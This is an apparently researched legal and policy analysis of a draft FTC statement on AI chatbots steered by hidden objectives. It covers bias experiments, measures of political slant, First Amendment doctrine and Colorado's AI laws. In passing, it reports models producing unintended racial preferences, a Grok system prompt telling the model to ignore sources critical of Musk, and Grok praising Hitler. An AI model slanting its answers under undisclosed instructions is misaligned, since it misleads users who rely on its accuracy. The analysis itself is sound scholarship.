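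Researchers at Anthropic had models advise a law professor on whether to admit students to a popular course. They described each student by race, sex, test score and grades, then changed only the race. When they asked only for a recommendation, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to favor admitting a Black student than an otherwise identical white one. When they also asked it to make recommendations "in no way based on the race or gender of the student" and to think first about how to avoid discrimination, it favored Black students by 7 points.

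Ganguli and colleagues called this over-correction. They wrote that it "may be desirable in certain contexts", such as decisions meant to correct for "historical injustices against marginalized groups", if local law allows it. In a footnote, they added that discrimination in favor of Black students "may be considered morally justified". But in their conclusion they took no position on which outcome was better and said they did not advocate using language models for admissions decisions.

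Fox News quotes the footnote and the main sentence, including its condition about local law, but its summary is less careful. It presents the passage as an argument that companies might benefit from overcorrecting, and it names five of the paper's 49 authors, including Amanda Askell. The researchers got the two results from the same model by changing the prompt, but Fox describes them as coming from one AI trained without human corrections and another trained with human input.

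The Commission then departed further from the source by writing of historical injustices "in the facts". Ganguli and colleagues were discussing whom to admit, and their model altered no facts. The person asking could also see the instruction, which was in the question itself. The paper is fair evidence that researchers at a large developer had considered favoring disadvantaged groups in some decisions. It does not show that Anthropic trained a product to falsify answers or concealed anything from customers.

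The experiment is more useful as a warning against inferring intent from results. The researchers asked for recommendations that ignored race and got recommendations that favored one race. The results also varied with the amount of post-training. When the researchers asked only for fairness, without having the model think first, it disfavored Black students by 15 points after 50 steps of training, treated the two groups equally at around 600 steps, and favored Black students by 10 points after 1,000. A developer that stopped at 1,000 because the model had become more helpful could have released a model with a racial preference that the developer never requested or measured. An investigator who had only the recommendations might think the preference was deliberate.

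In another experiment, the researchers had the model fill in pronouns for people in different occupations. Depending on the instruction, its pronouns could match the real share of women in each job or have no relation to it. The researchers did not say which result was better. In a policy brief about the research, Anthropic (2023) warned that the same techniques could make a model's outputs more stereotypical or biased.

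### What measurements of political slant can show

Researchers have tried to measure slant across many questions instead of arguing over single answers. In a 2024 *PLOS ONE* study, David Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models, and most came out left of center. He also tested several models that had only been pre-trained. They scored near the center on average, but their answers were often too incoherent to be reliable. If that difference is real, post-training produces much of the slant, which could come from a developer's policy or from raters who had no instructions about politics.

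Such tests also force a model to give opinions that most users never ask for. Rozado and Tetlock's 2026 paper, *Assessing Political Bias in AI Systems*, proposes separating viewpoint preferences from "epistemic integrity". A chatbot might favor higher taxes when pressed for an opinion and still describe the evidence fairly, while another that gives no opinion might hold one side to a stricter standard of evidence. The distinction is useful for the FTC because a customer who wants accurate answers has more reason to worry about the double standard than about the opinion.

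Developers test for double standards themselves. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had scored 94 percent for political even-handedness (Roytburg, 2025, *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*). The company gave the model 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair asking for the same task from opposing political sides. The same model then judged whether the two responses were equally thorough and engaged. By the same measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66.

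Anthropic's model was grading itself as well as its competitors, although the company published the test so that others could check it. Grok was scored only four months after it had been praising Hitler on X, and an average score can miss behavior like that. A model can be even-handed under its usual instructions and behave very differently under new ones.

OpenAI published its own evaluation in October 2025. It used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and scored the answers for faults such as expressing personal political views or covering only one side. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with politics, so that estimate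 is a poor measure of bias in the ones that do.

In Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), more than 10,000 Americans compared answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, they perceived nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. Both Democrats and Republicans saw this slant, though Republicans saw a stronger one. When the researchers asked the models for more neutral answers, respondents perceived less slant.

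These ratings can't establish that an answer was false, because people may see an accurate answer as partisan when the facts help one party. xAI's models had the second-strongest perceived leftward slant, after OpenAI's. xAI probably didn't intend this, since Musk had promoted his company's Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI.

To learn more about cause, researchers have to run experiments. USC Information Sciences Institute's *How Easy Is It to Get AIs to Talk Like a Partisan* describes 2024 research on an early version of ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2. Both leaned left at the start, and the team found that further training could shift their politics, so a developer could easily slant a model on purpose. The team also found that a slant learned on one topic could spread to others, so a developer might slant a model by accident while training it for something else.

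Outsiders can compare a commercial model's answers, even though they usually can't retrain it. *Don't Change My View* (2025) presents a statistical method for detecting possible steering from shifts in a system's answers to related questions, without access to the model's internals. The team that studied state media asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. According to UC San Diego, they reasoned that a government's influence on training data should be clearest in that country's main language.

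The FTC could use such comparisons to decide what to investigate. If a chatbot's answers on one subject changed sharply overnight and the company had announced nothing, investigators would have good reason to demand its system prompts and change logs. A consistent slant across thousands of questions would be a much weaker reason to suspect a hidden objective, because the training text, the raters or a deliberate policy could have produced it.

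## The First Amendment dispute

If the FTC found an instruction in a developer's files that plainly steers its chatbot on political questions, the developer could admit to the instruction and argue that the First Amendment protects it as speech. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to rules that depend on what a speaker says. The government must then show that the rule is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest, which it seldom manages to do.

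Courts give commercial speech, which mainly proposes a sale, less protection than other speech, and they give misleading advertising none. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the FTC would be regulating a company's advertisements or its chatbot's answers.

### Steering as editing

The critics rely most on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms could moderate posts. Texas said it wanted to correct feeds it thought were skewed against conservatives. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority wrote that platforms express themselves when they choose which posts to show and how to arrange them. It added that it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private speech. Techdirt argues that the FTC's "steering" is editing as the Supreme Court describes it.

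The critics also cite *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Court gave video games full protection even though companies sell them for profit and players' actions change what appears on the screen. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research center that wants the draft substantially revised, compares chatbots to search engines. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), a federal court in New York treated a search engine's selection of results as editorial judgment and ruled for the Chinese company, which was accused of leaving out pro-democracy material. If that ruling is right, the First Amendment can protect results far more slanted than anything the Commission describes.

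Speakers at a September panel hosted by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) disagreed about which of a developer's choices are expressive. Megan Iorio of EPIC said that some are expressive "but a lot of them are not". Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, the technology trade group in the *Moody* case, counted even how strongly a model pushes back against a user as an expressive decision.

The Commission can point out that *Moody* was about feeds and that the Court did not decide how its reasoning applies to AI. In a concurrence that Sayyed quotes, Justice Barrett asked, "And what about AI, which is rapidly evolving?" Barrett wrote that if a platform lets a language model decide which posts to remove, it may be unclear whether a human being has made an expressive choice. The majority also did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave online.

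Lower courts are now considering that reserved question. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Jose declined to block a California law restricting personalized feeds because Google, Meta and TikTok had not shown that it infringed their rights, according to Law360's *Google, Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law*. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticizes the ruling for protecting a platform's decision to block a post but not its decision to recommend one.

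This reasoning helps the FTC less than it appears to. A chatbot that gives users whatever they ask for somewhat resembles a personalized feed. But a developer that trains its chatbot to move overlooked physicists up a list is applying its own standard, which is the kind of choice that *Moody* protects. More deliberate steering makes it easier for the FTC to prove a hidden objective, but it also strengthens the developer's claim that it was editing.

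### What courts have said about chatbots

The first federal court to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech did not decide the question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following months of intimate exchanges with it. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. Judge Anne Conway wrote in 2025 that, at that stage, she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, and she let claims about the product's design go forward. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

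Both sides can overread *Garcia*. Conway did not rule out that chatbot output is speech. Dobson Santiago points out in *The Listener's First Amendment* (2026) that Conway also let the company assert its users' right to receive what the chatbot wrote. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) objects to treating a chatbot as an ordinary product, because its "entire function is to emit speech".

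Other courts have applied speech law to chatbots without settling the issue:

- In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 after ChatGPT falsely described a radio host as an embezzler. The judge applied ordinary defamation rules, including the extra protection for speech about public figures.
- In July 2026 Google failed to get a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).
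- Federal courts in California and Hawaii have protected political speech that people made with AI, as the ACLU notes. Those rulings are about the person who publishes the material and say little about the developer.
- In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, the widow of a victim is arguing that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a shield, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

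Dobson Santiago thinks the courts are asking the wrong question, because the First Amendment also protects people who want to read or listen. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda. The addressees had First Amendment rights even though the senders, which were foreign governments, may have had none. The article also discusses Blackie the Talking Cat. An appeals court refused to hear Blackie's free-speech claim because a cat is not a person, but it did not consider whether someone who wanted to hear Blackie had a claim.

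On this view, the FTC can't win merely by showing that a chatbot is not a speaker. The Future of Free Speech (2026), a free-speech group, makes the same point by quoting Justice Brennan's concurrence in *Lamont* about a "barren marketplace of ideas that had only sellers and no buyers".

But listeners' rights can also weigh against the developer. A student who asked for a citation ranking and got an adjusted one didn't get the information they wanted, and deception law exists partly to protect that student. The Supreme Court first protected ordinary advertising in a 1976 case about drug prices. It relied on consumers' interest in information, and it still left states free to stop misleading advertisements. A listener's right to hear a slanted chatbot therefore does not necessarily give its developer a right to sell it as unslanted.

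### Whether the FTC would have to judge the truth

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation infer from a 2012 Supreme Court ruling that the FTC can't claim a general power over the accuracy of what chatbots write. The Court struck down the law under which Xavier Alvarez had been prosecuted for falsely claiming, at a public meeting, to have received the Medal of Honor. Nobody disputed that he had lied, and checking his claim required no political judgment, but the Court still refused to recognize a general First Amendment exception for false statements.

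Most political questions are much harder to judge than Alvarez's claim. The Washington Legal Foundation contrasts asking who the fortieth president was, which anyone can answer, with asking why Ronald Reagan won the 1980 election. An answer to the second question might stress inflation, the hostages in Iran, Reagan's charm or Jimmy Carter's weakness, and the foundation asks which of these emphases would be evidence of ideological bias.

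Sayyed's answer is that liability attaches to "the mismatch between representations and reality", so the FTC would punish a company for falsely describing its chatbot, not for the opinions in the chatbot's answers. He adds that fraud remains one of the few traditional categories of speech that the government may regulate based on content.

Fraud is an imperfect fit, however, because it traditionally requires that the speaker knew the statement was false, whereas a company can violate Section 5 unintentionally. ICLE adds that, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates*, the government can't escape the First Amendment by labeling a case "fraud", and falsity alone isn't enough. The Commission would therefore have to rely mainly on the rule about misleading commercial speech, which does not depend on intent but does require an advertisement.

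The FTC's case against Agora Financial shows how this could work. The defendants sold *The Doctor's Guide*, a book setting out a program that supposedly reversed Type 2 diabetes. In 2020 a federal court in Maryland declined to decide whether the book's medical advice was sound, reasoning that the defendants were selling a book and not a treatment. But it found two misrepresentations in the advertising. The advertisements said the program had nothing to do with changing one's diet, when part of it was entirely about diet. They also said the program was "scientifically proven" to work in 28 days, though nobody had tested that.

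The court could tell that the diet claim was false by checking the book, without forming any view about diabetes. Similarly, if a company advertises that it gives its chatbot no political instructions but uses a system prompt to instruct it to favor one party, a court can compare the advertisement with the system prompt without deciding whether the party deserves to be favored.

Szóka and colleagues draw a narrower lesson from the Agora case. They say that the FTC has brought such cases only over health claims that were easy to disprove, and that it "cannot police claims of accuracy or objectivity without policing accuracy and objectivity". That seems right when a company has promised only accuracy and the FTC's only evidence is a set of the AI's answers, but wrong when the company's own instructions contradict a specific promise. General promises such as "we value free expression" fall in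 between, and courts have given little help to plaintiffs who sue over them. In 2020 an appeals court rejected PragerU's claim that YouTube had falsely advertised its commitment to free speech, because the company's statements were too lofty to be measured.

The Commission's reply is weakest where it finds the promise in the product itself rather than in an advertisement. A court then has no separate commercial speech to judge, only the AI's answers. Charging for a subscription doesn't turn those answers into advertising, any more than a cover price turns a novel into an advertisement. Szóka and colleagues show that encyclopedia publishers made much bolder promises than AI companies do. Britannica offered the "sum of human knowledge" in 1910, and the *Encyclopedia Americana* promised in 1922 to be free of political and religious bias. The FTC sued encyclopedia publishers several times over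 their sales practices, but Szóka and colleagues say it has never policed an encyclopedia's objectivity.

They also dispute the Commission's claim that a company's motive is irrelevant. They argue that speech is commercial only if the speaker has an economic motive, and that the FTC has no jurisdiction without one. This objection is stronger for a chatbot's answers than for the developer's advertisements. A developer may slant the answers purely out of conviction, but it still advertises the chatbot to sell it.

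### Examples that all point one way

Courts are especially hostile to viewpoint discrimination, in which the government restricts speech because of the opinion it expresses. The Commission's examples of suspect objectives are "equity", correcting "historical injustices", avoiding liability for uneven effects on protected groups, and "left-wing ideology". Sayyed complains that these are all associated with one side of politics, and that the draft exempts safety and cybersecurity limits without analyzing whether they are deceptive.

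Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation trace the pattern to Trump's 2025 order on government AI purchasing, which listed ideas such as "critical race theory", "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as objectionable. They accept that the government may well be entitled to such preferences when it buys AI systems for itself, but they object to applying the list to the systems everyone else buys.

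The Supreme Court strengthened this objection on March 31, 2026, in *Chiles v. Salazar*, a licensed counselor's challenge to Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors as it applied to talk therapy. Sayyed cites the decision for the rule that viewpoint-based regulation of speech is presumptively unconstitutional, even when it applies to licensed professionals speaking to one client at a time, and for the principle that a law's label doesn't determine whether it regulates speech. A developer could argue that if the state can't choose between viewpoints in a counselor's office, the FTC can't do so in a private chat, even if it calls the policy consumer protection.

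The Commission can cite *Chiles* too. According to Sayyed, the Court repeated there that fraud is among the historic exceptions to First Amendment protection, so a counselor who lied about being licensed could not use the decision as a defense. The ACLU uses *Chiles* to separate speech from conduct. On the ACLU's reading, governments may regulate a system that rejects job applicants much as they regulate outdoor fires or the sale of contraband.

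The one-sided examples would not necessarily invalidate the whole theory. The Commission's rule that motive is no defense would apply equally to a chatbot that secretly promoted tax cuts. Sayyed's proposal to treat every kind of undisclosed objective alike would make the text much easier to defend. A company could still cite the original draft as evidence of why the FTC chose to sue it.

The Commission treats the First Amendment mostly as a limit on states. In footnote 44 it writes that a law restricting truthful speech because it might lead someone else to discriminate unintentionally "would not survive First Amendment scrutiny". It then calls the matter "orthogonal" to its analysis of the FTC Act. The amendment also limits the Commission, so a final statement would need to explain how the agency's own theory is consistent with it.

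### Confessing an ideology

The Commission says that a company can avoid this by disclosing its objectives clearly enough. Critics answer that the government can't force people to describe themselves on its terms. They cite Supreme Court decisions that let schoolchildren refuse to salute the flag and a driver cover up the state motto on a license plate.

Businesses have less freedom to stay silent about what they sell. In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no fees if they lost, and the Court held that the state could require him to mention that they might still owe court costs. The government can require such a disclosure if it is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to extend this standard to a California law that required clinics run by opponents of abortion to provide a notice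 about state-funded services, including abortion.

A statement that "our chatbot puts equity ahead of accuracy" looks more like the abortion notice than the notice about court costs. Public Knowledge and its co-signers call it a profession of belief. They cite a 2015 appeals court decision against a rule on minerals from war zones. The judges in that case objected to making a company "publicly condemn itself". The ACLU cites *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, faulted a law that made platforms state their policy views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics".

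Sayyed replies that a company may describe its objectives "voluntarily and in its own words". For example, the developer could put a notice above the student's list explaining that it moves up scientists it thinks universities overlooked. It would then be explaining what the system does without admitting to an ideology or conceding that the list is worse. A company that believes in its adjustment should be willing to publish such a notice.

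Whether this reply works depends on what disclosure the FTC would accept. The Commission wants one that would "dispel the notion that the system is designed to give the best answer possible". But the developer may sincerely believe that its list *is* the best answer, which Szóka and colleagues call a matter of opinion. If the FTC accepted the developer's notice, most of the constitutional problem would disappear. If it insisted on an admission that accuracy came second, it would be asking the company to condemn itself. Sayyed suggests that the statement expressly promise to treat an accurate, factual description as sufficient, which would be a simple fix.

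Public Knowledge and its co-signers point out that a company accused of false advertising can normally stop making the claim. An AI company might delete "accurate" from its home page and still be at risk, because the Commission infers the same promise from the nature of the product. The company would then have to change its chatbot or publish the disclosure, which makes the disclosure harder to defend as voluntary.

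### A warning without a lawsuit

The policy statement would not be legally binding, but a government can suppress speech without issuing an order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it thought unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers visited distributors to ask what they had done in response, and one distributor stopped selling the listed titles. The Court treated this as a prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before any court has found the speech unlawful.

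Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation say the draft would work the same way. They argue that a developer that can't tell which disclosures are adequate will block even answers the policy would allow, and no judge will ever review those answers. The Washington Legal Foundation expects companies to reduce their chatbots' output to "the blandest of beiges".

This legal argument is less persuasive than the others. In *Bantam Books*, the Rhode Island commission named particular books and followed up with particular sellers. The FTC's draft does not identify any answer that a company must remove, and it quotes OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI without accusing them of steering. Agencies often announce how they read a statute. If that alone were a prior restraint, the 1983 letter on deception would be one too. *Bantam Books* would be far more relevant if officials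 used the statement to pressure a particular company over particular answers.

The vagueness is still a problem because a company can't know in advance how prominent its disclosure must be. Courts require rules that affect speech to be more precise than most other rules.

### Would the theory cover a newspaper?

Public Knowledge and its co-signers ask readers to imagine the same policy applied to the press. In their example, an agency says that newspapers claim to report the truth and that readers rely on them, and concludes that a paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. Techdirt asks whether cable news channels would have to run their editorial criteria across the bottom of the screen, noting that Newsmax promises "real news" and One America News calls itself a credible source.

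Suppose a newspaper's slogan is "The truth, every morning", and its owner has secretly told the editors to keep factory closures off the front page until after an election. Every step in the Commission's argument would apply to the newspaper. It has promised truth, its readers rely on that promise, a hidden objective shapes the product, and the owner's motive is no excuse. But a court would almost certainly not let the FTC bring the case. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a newspaper may decide what to print and how to treat public issues, "whether fair or unfair".

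Audience expectations are a poor basis for a constitutional distinction between newspapers and chatbots, even if, as the Commission could argue, newspaper readers expect some slant and chatbot users don't. If a survey found that most readers of a local paper believed it to be neutral, the FTC would not gain the power to correct its front page.

Now suppose that the newspaper also advertises, "Our owner never sees a story before you do," when the owner approves the front page every night. The promise is specific enough that a few emails would disprove it, and the FTC would not have to decide how much space a factory closure deserves. A court might well allow this case, although judges would worry about investigators reading a newsroom's emails. The comparison therefore defeats the broad theory that selling the product implies a promise of truth, but not a narrower theory limited to specific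 false statements about how a company makes its product.

The comparison with newspapers is also limited because AI systems do things newspapers don't, such as filling in spreadsheets and screening tenants. When a system performs a task instead of discussing public affairs, the government has more room to regulate it, and accuracy is usually easier to test.

### What critics would have companies publish instead

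Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation want AI companies to disclose more, but they want facts instead of confessions. They suggest three measures, none of which the Commission has proposed:

| Measure | What users would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards | Standard technical facts about a model, set out like a nutrition label | May reveal little about hidden objectives |
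| System prompts | The standing instructions a chatbot receives before each question | Omit whatever the model learned in training |
| Benchmark results | Scores on an agreed set of tests | Researchers dispute what many tests measure |

Model cards are probably the easiest to defend in court. Many developers already publish them, though not in a standard form, and the contents can be limited to plain facts. That limit also makes them less useful here, because the student could read a card listing the sources of the training text and still not learn that raters had preferred lists with a few women on them.

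System prompts are more directly relevant to steering. A rule requiring companies to publish them would have exposed the instruction for Grok to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk. The three groups argue that such a rule might survive because the text already exists. This argument is reasonable but may not succeed, since a newspaper's internal instructions to its editors also already exist, and a law requiring their publication would meet fierce resistance. Companies might also move sensitive instructions from the prompt into training, where the rule would not apply.

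The groups concede that mandatory benchmarks are premature. They cite a review of benchmark research in which nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. A required score for political neutrality would raise another problem, because the company would have to publish a result based on someone else's idea of neutrality. The groups think benchmarks are better used as evidence for claims that companies already choose to make. The FTC could have asked Workado for such evidence without compelling any new speech.

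The closest thing to a test of these ideas is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that took effect on January 1, 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI argued that this compels speech and would reveal trade secrets. On March 4, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes the ruling as finding that the law is probably constitutional. But Bernal also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026).

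According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had published no decision ten days later. In a separate case that month, the court let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. It temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. Companies can largely measure the emissions they must still report, while the blocked disclosures involve more estimates and predictions. If the court treats AI disclosures similarly, a requirement to list data sources should be more likely to survive than a requirement to write an essay on a model's biases. Sokhansanj and Arnold make the same distinction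 in their Lawfare article on AI transparency laws.

xAI's argument on appeal could have an odd effect on the FTC's proposal. The Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI, explains that xAI wants the *Zauderer* rule confined to disclosures that prevent deception in advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. That would endanger many general transparency laws, and probably the critics' alternatives with them. The FTC's disclosures are at least meant to prevent deception, so they would have a better claim to the narrower rule, provided that the Commission asked only for facts.

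## Colorado's AI law and the claim that federal law overrides it

The FTC's main example of a state law that might push AI companies to deceive people is Colorado's AI law. The state wrote it in 2024 and rewrote it in 2026, and the new version has much less for the FTC to object to.

### The two Colorado laws

Governor Jared Polis signed the original act, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It applied to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Developers had to use reasonable care to avoid "algorithmic discrimination", according to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). Deployers, the businesses that use such systems on people, had a similar duty. The trade publication HR Dive reported that deployers also had to run a risk management program, assess each system's impact every year and after modifications, and notify consumers.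 A deployer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general, according to a summary from the New Mexico Legislature.

Colorado's 2024 act defined "algorithmic discrimination" to include uneven effects on protected groups as well as deliberate unequal treatment. The act did not order anyone to change an AI system's output. But a developer that found its lending model turning down Black applicants more often than similar white ones could hardly have shown reasonable care if it left the model unchanged. The FTC's concern about pressure on outputs was therefore fair as applied to the 2024 act. Colorado never enforced the act. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026, and then replaced it in May.

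The replacement, SB 26-189, took less than two weeks to pass. Legislators introduced it on May 1, the Senate gave final approval on May 12 by 34 votes to 1, and Polis signed it two days later, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It dropped the most demanding parts of the original:

| | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No, but existing discrimination laws still apply |
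| Risk programs and yearly impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | No |
| Notice to consumers | Yes | Yes, with an explanation after an adverse decision |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |
| Start | Never took effect | January 1, 2027 |

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that processes personal data and helps decide someone's access to education, work, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. The technology must "materially influence" the decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking applicants. A general chatbot falls outside the act if nobody markets or configures it for such decisions and its usage policy prohibits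 them. The act also excludes search, advertising and content moderation. It therefore does not apply when a student asks a chatbot for a list of physicists.

Developers must give each deployer a description of the system's intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data and known limitations, along with instructions for monitoring the system and having a person review its results. They must also announce updates likely to change the outputs in a relevant way. Both developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years.

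Deployers must tell people in advance that they use such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the system played. That person can ask to correct wrong personal data and can request a human review. The deployer must provide the review if it is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and may not simply default to the system's output.

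A violation of SB 26-189 counts as a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which sets the penalties. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless a fix is impossible or the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time, so it does not appear to have expected many prosecutions.

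### Whether the new act requires anyone to change an output

SB 26-189 does not require developers to change what their systems produce. Its right to correct data covers facts, such as a wrong employment date, and the act explicitly excludes "opinions, predictions, scores". Correcting a wrong date should make the output more accurate. A human reviewer can overrule the decision without changing the system's score.

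Some pressure remains because of the act's provision on discrimination suits. A developer or deployer may be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws for a decision that the technology materially influenced. The court must divide fault between the two according to each one's share in the violation. The developer is liable under this provision only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or contracted for. The act also voids contract clauses that shift the cost of one company's discrimination onto the other. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says companies should therefore review their AI vendor contracts immediately.

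The FTC objects that this liability gives developers a reason to adjust their systems, and writes that the new law "poses many of the same concerns" as the old one. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the Commission sees no difference in the liability the two laws create for AI companies.

However, the 2024 act imposed a new duty to prevent discrimination, while the 2026 act divides responsibility for discrimination that other Colorado laws already prohibit. The FTC's objection to SB 26-189 is therefore mostly an objection to ordinary discrimination law. An employer that screens applicants with a paper test instead of AI has much the same reason to check whether the test puts women at a disadvantage.

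### xAI's suit and the April order

On April 9, 2026, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court in Denver to stop SB 24-205. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. xAI objected in particular to an exemption for discrimination intended to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", arguing that Colorado had written discrimination into a law meant to prevent it.

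The Justice Department asked to join the suit on April 24, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government join an equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important. The department argued that deployers afraid of liability would adjust their systems until disparities disappeared, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". In a Justice Department statement (2026), Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate said that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results".

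That is much the same worry as the FTC's, but neither xAI nor the Justice Department based its case on the FTC Act. If they won, the court would be ruling that Colorado violated the Constitution, and the FTC's preemption theory would remain untested.

According to Proskauer, Weiser told the court that his office would not enforce the act, or any replacement, until it had finished writing rules. On April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted a joint request to suspend the case. His order bars Weiser from starting an enforcement action or investigation over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must make that request within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. The order also covers any replacement from the same legislative session, including SB 26-189. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's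 xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) correctly describes the law as paused, but Chung did not decide whether it was constitutional.

As of November 16, the docket showed no injunction request and no further ruling. Weiser's office published draft rules on August 11. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, reports that the draft contained detailed standards for when AI materially influences a decision, what deployers must tell people after an adverse outcome, and what counts as meaningful human review. The office revised the draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26.

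In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Weiser's office kept the January 1 date but said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected that such a policy statement does not bind future enforcement decisions.

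The act gives Weiser until January 1 to adopt the main rules. If his office adopted them that day, xAI would have until January 29 to file its request, and the office could never pursue violations from the weeks before the ruling. The act will therefore probably be in effect for some time before anyone who violates it risks a penalty.

However, the order restrains only the attorney general. A rejected applicant can still sue under Colorado's older discrimination laws, and the new rules on dividing fault apply to decisions made from January 1. Courts can therefore apply the provision the FTC objects to most in private suits while the order remains in force.

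xAI will probably have to rewrite its complaint. SB 26-189 does not contain the exemption for promoting diversity, which was a main target of the equal protection claim. xAI can also keep Grok outside the act by not marketing it for decisions about jobs or loans and by prohibiting such uses. That may make it harder for the company to show that the new act harms it.

### Two sentences and a pipeline case

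Federal law can displace state law in several ways. Congress can say so in a statute, or it can regulate a subject so completely that it leaves the states no room. As Tech Policy Press explains, Section 5 does neither, and every state has its own consumer protection laws. The FTC can therefore rely only on conflict preemption. It must show that a company can't obey both laws, or that the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve.

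The Commission accepts this. It argues, in two sentences that Reed Smith quotes, that federal law implicitly displaces any state law that "conflicts with a Federal regulatory scheme", and that a state law requiring an AI firm to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5's purpose of protecting them.

The proposed statement cites one case for its claim that federal law overrides Colorado's, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988). Michigan had required interstate gas pipeline companies to get state approval before issuing long-term securities. The Supreme Court held that federal law overrode the requirement because Congress had given a federal agency comprehensive control over interstate gas rates and facilities, including tools for examining how pipelines were financed. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation point out that Section 5 is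 nothing like that scheme, since it prohibits deception in general and does not put the FTC in charge of AI design.

The FTC may have cited *Schneidewind* only for its general description of conflict preemption, which would be unobjectionable. The FTC's second sentence is also correct. If a state made developers advertise "unfiltered" answers while requiring them to filter those answers, Section 5 would displace that law even without a policy statement.

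But the argument works only if a state law requires deception, and the Commission has not identified one that does. Colorado's act may lead a company to adjust its system, but that deceives nobody unless the company hides the change or describes the system falsely, and the act requires neither. Sayyed argues that there is no conflict by the Commission's own reasoning, because the Commission says a clear disclosure can prevent deception. A company can therefore follow Colorado's law and disclose what it has done.

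### A hiring program in January 2027

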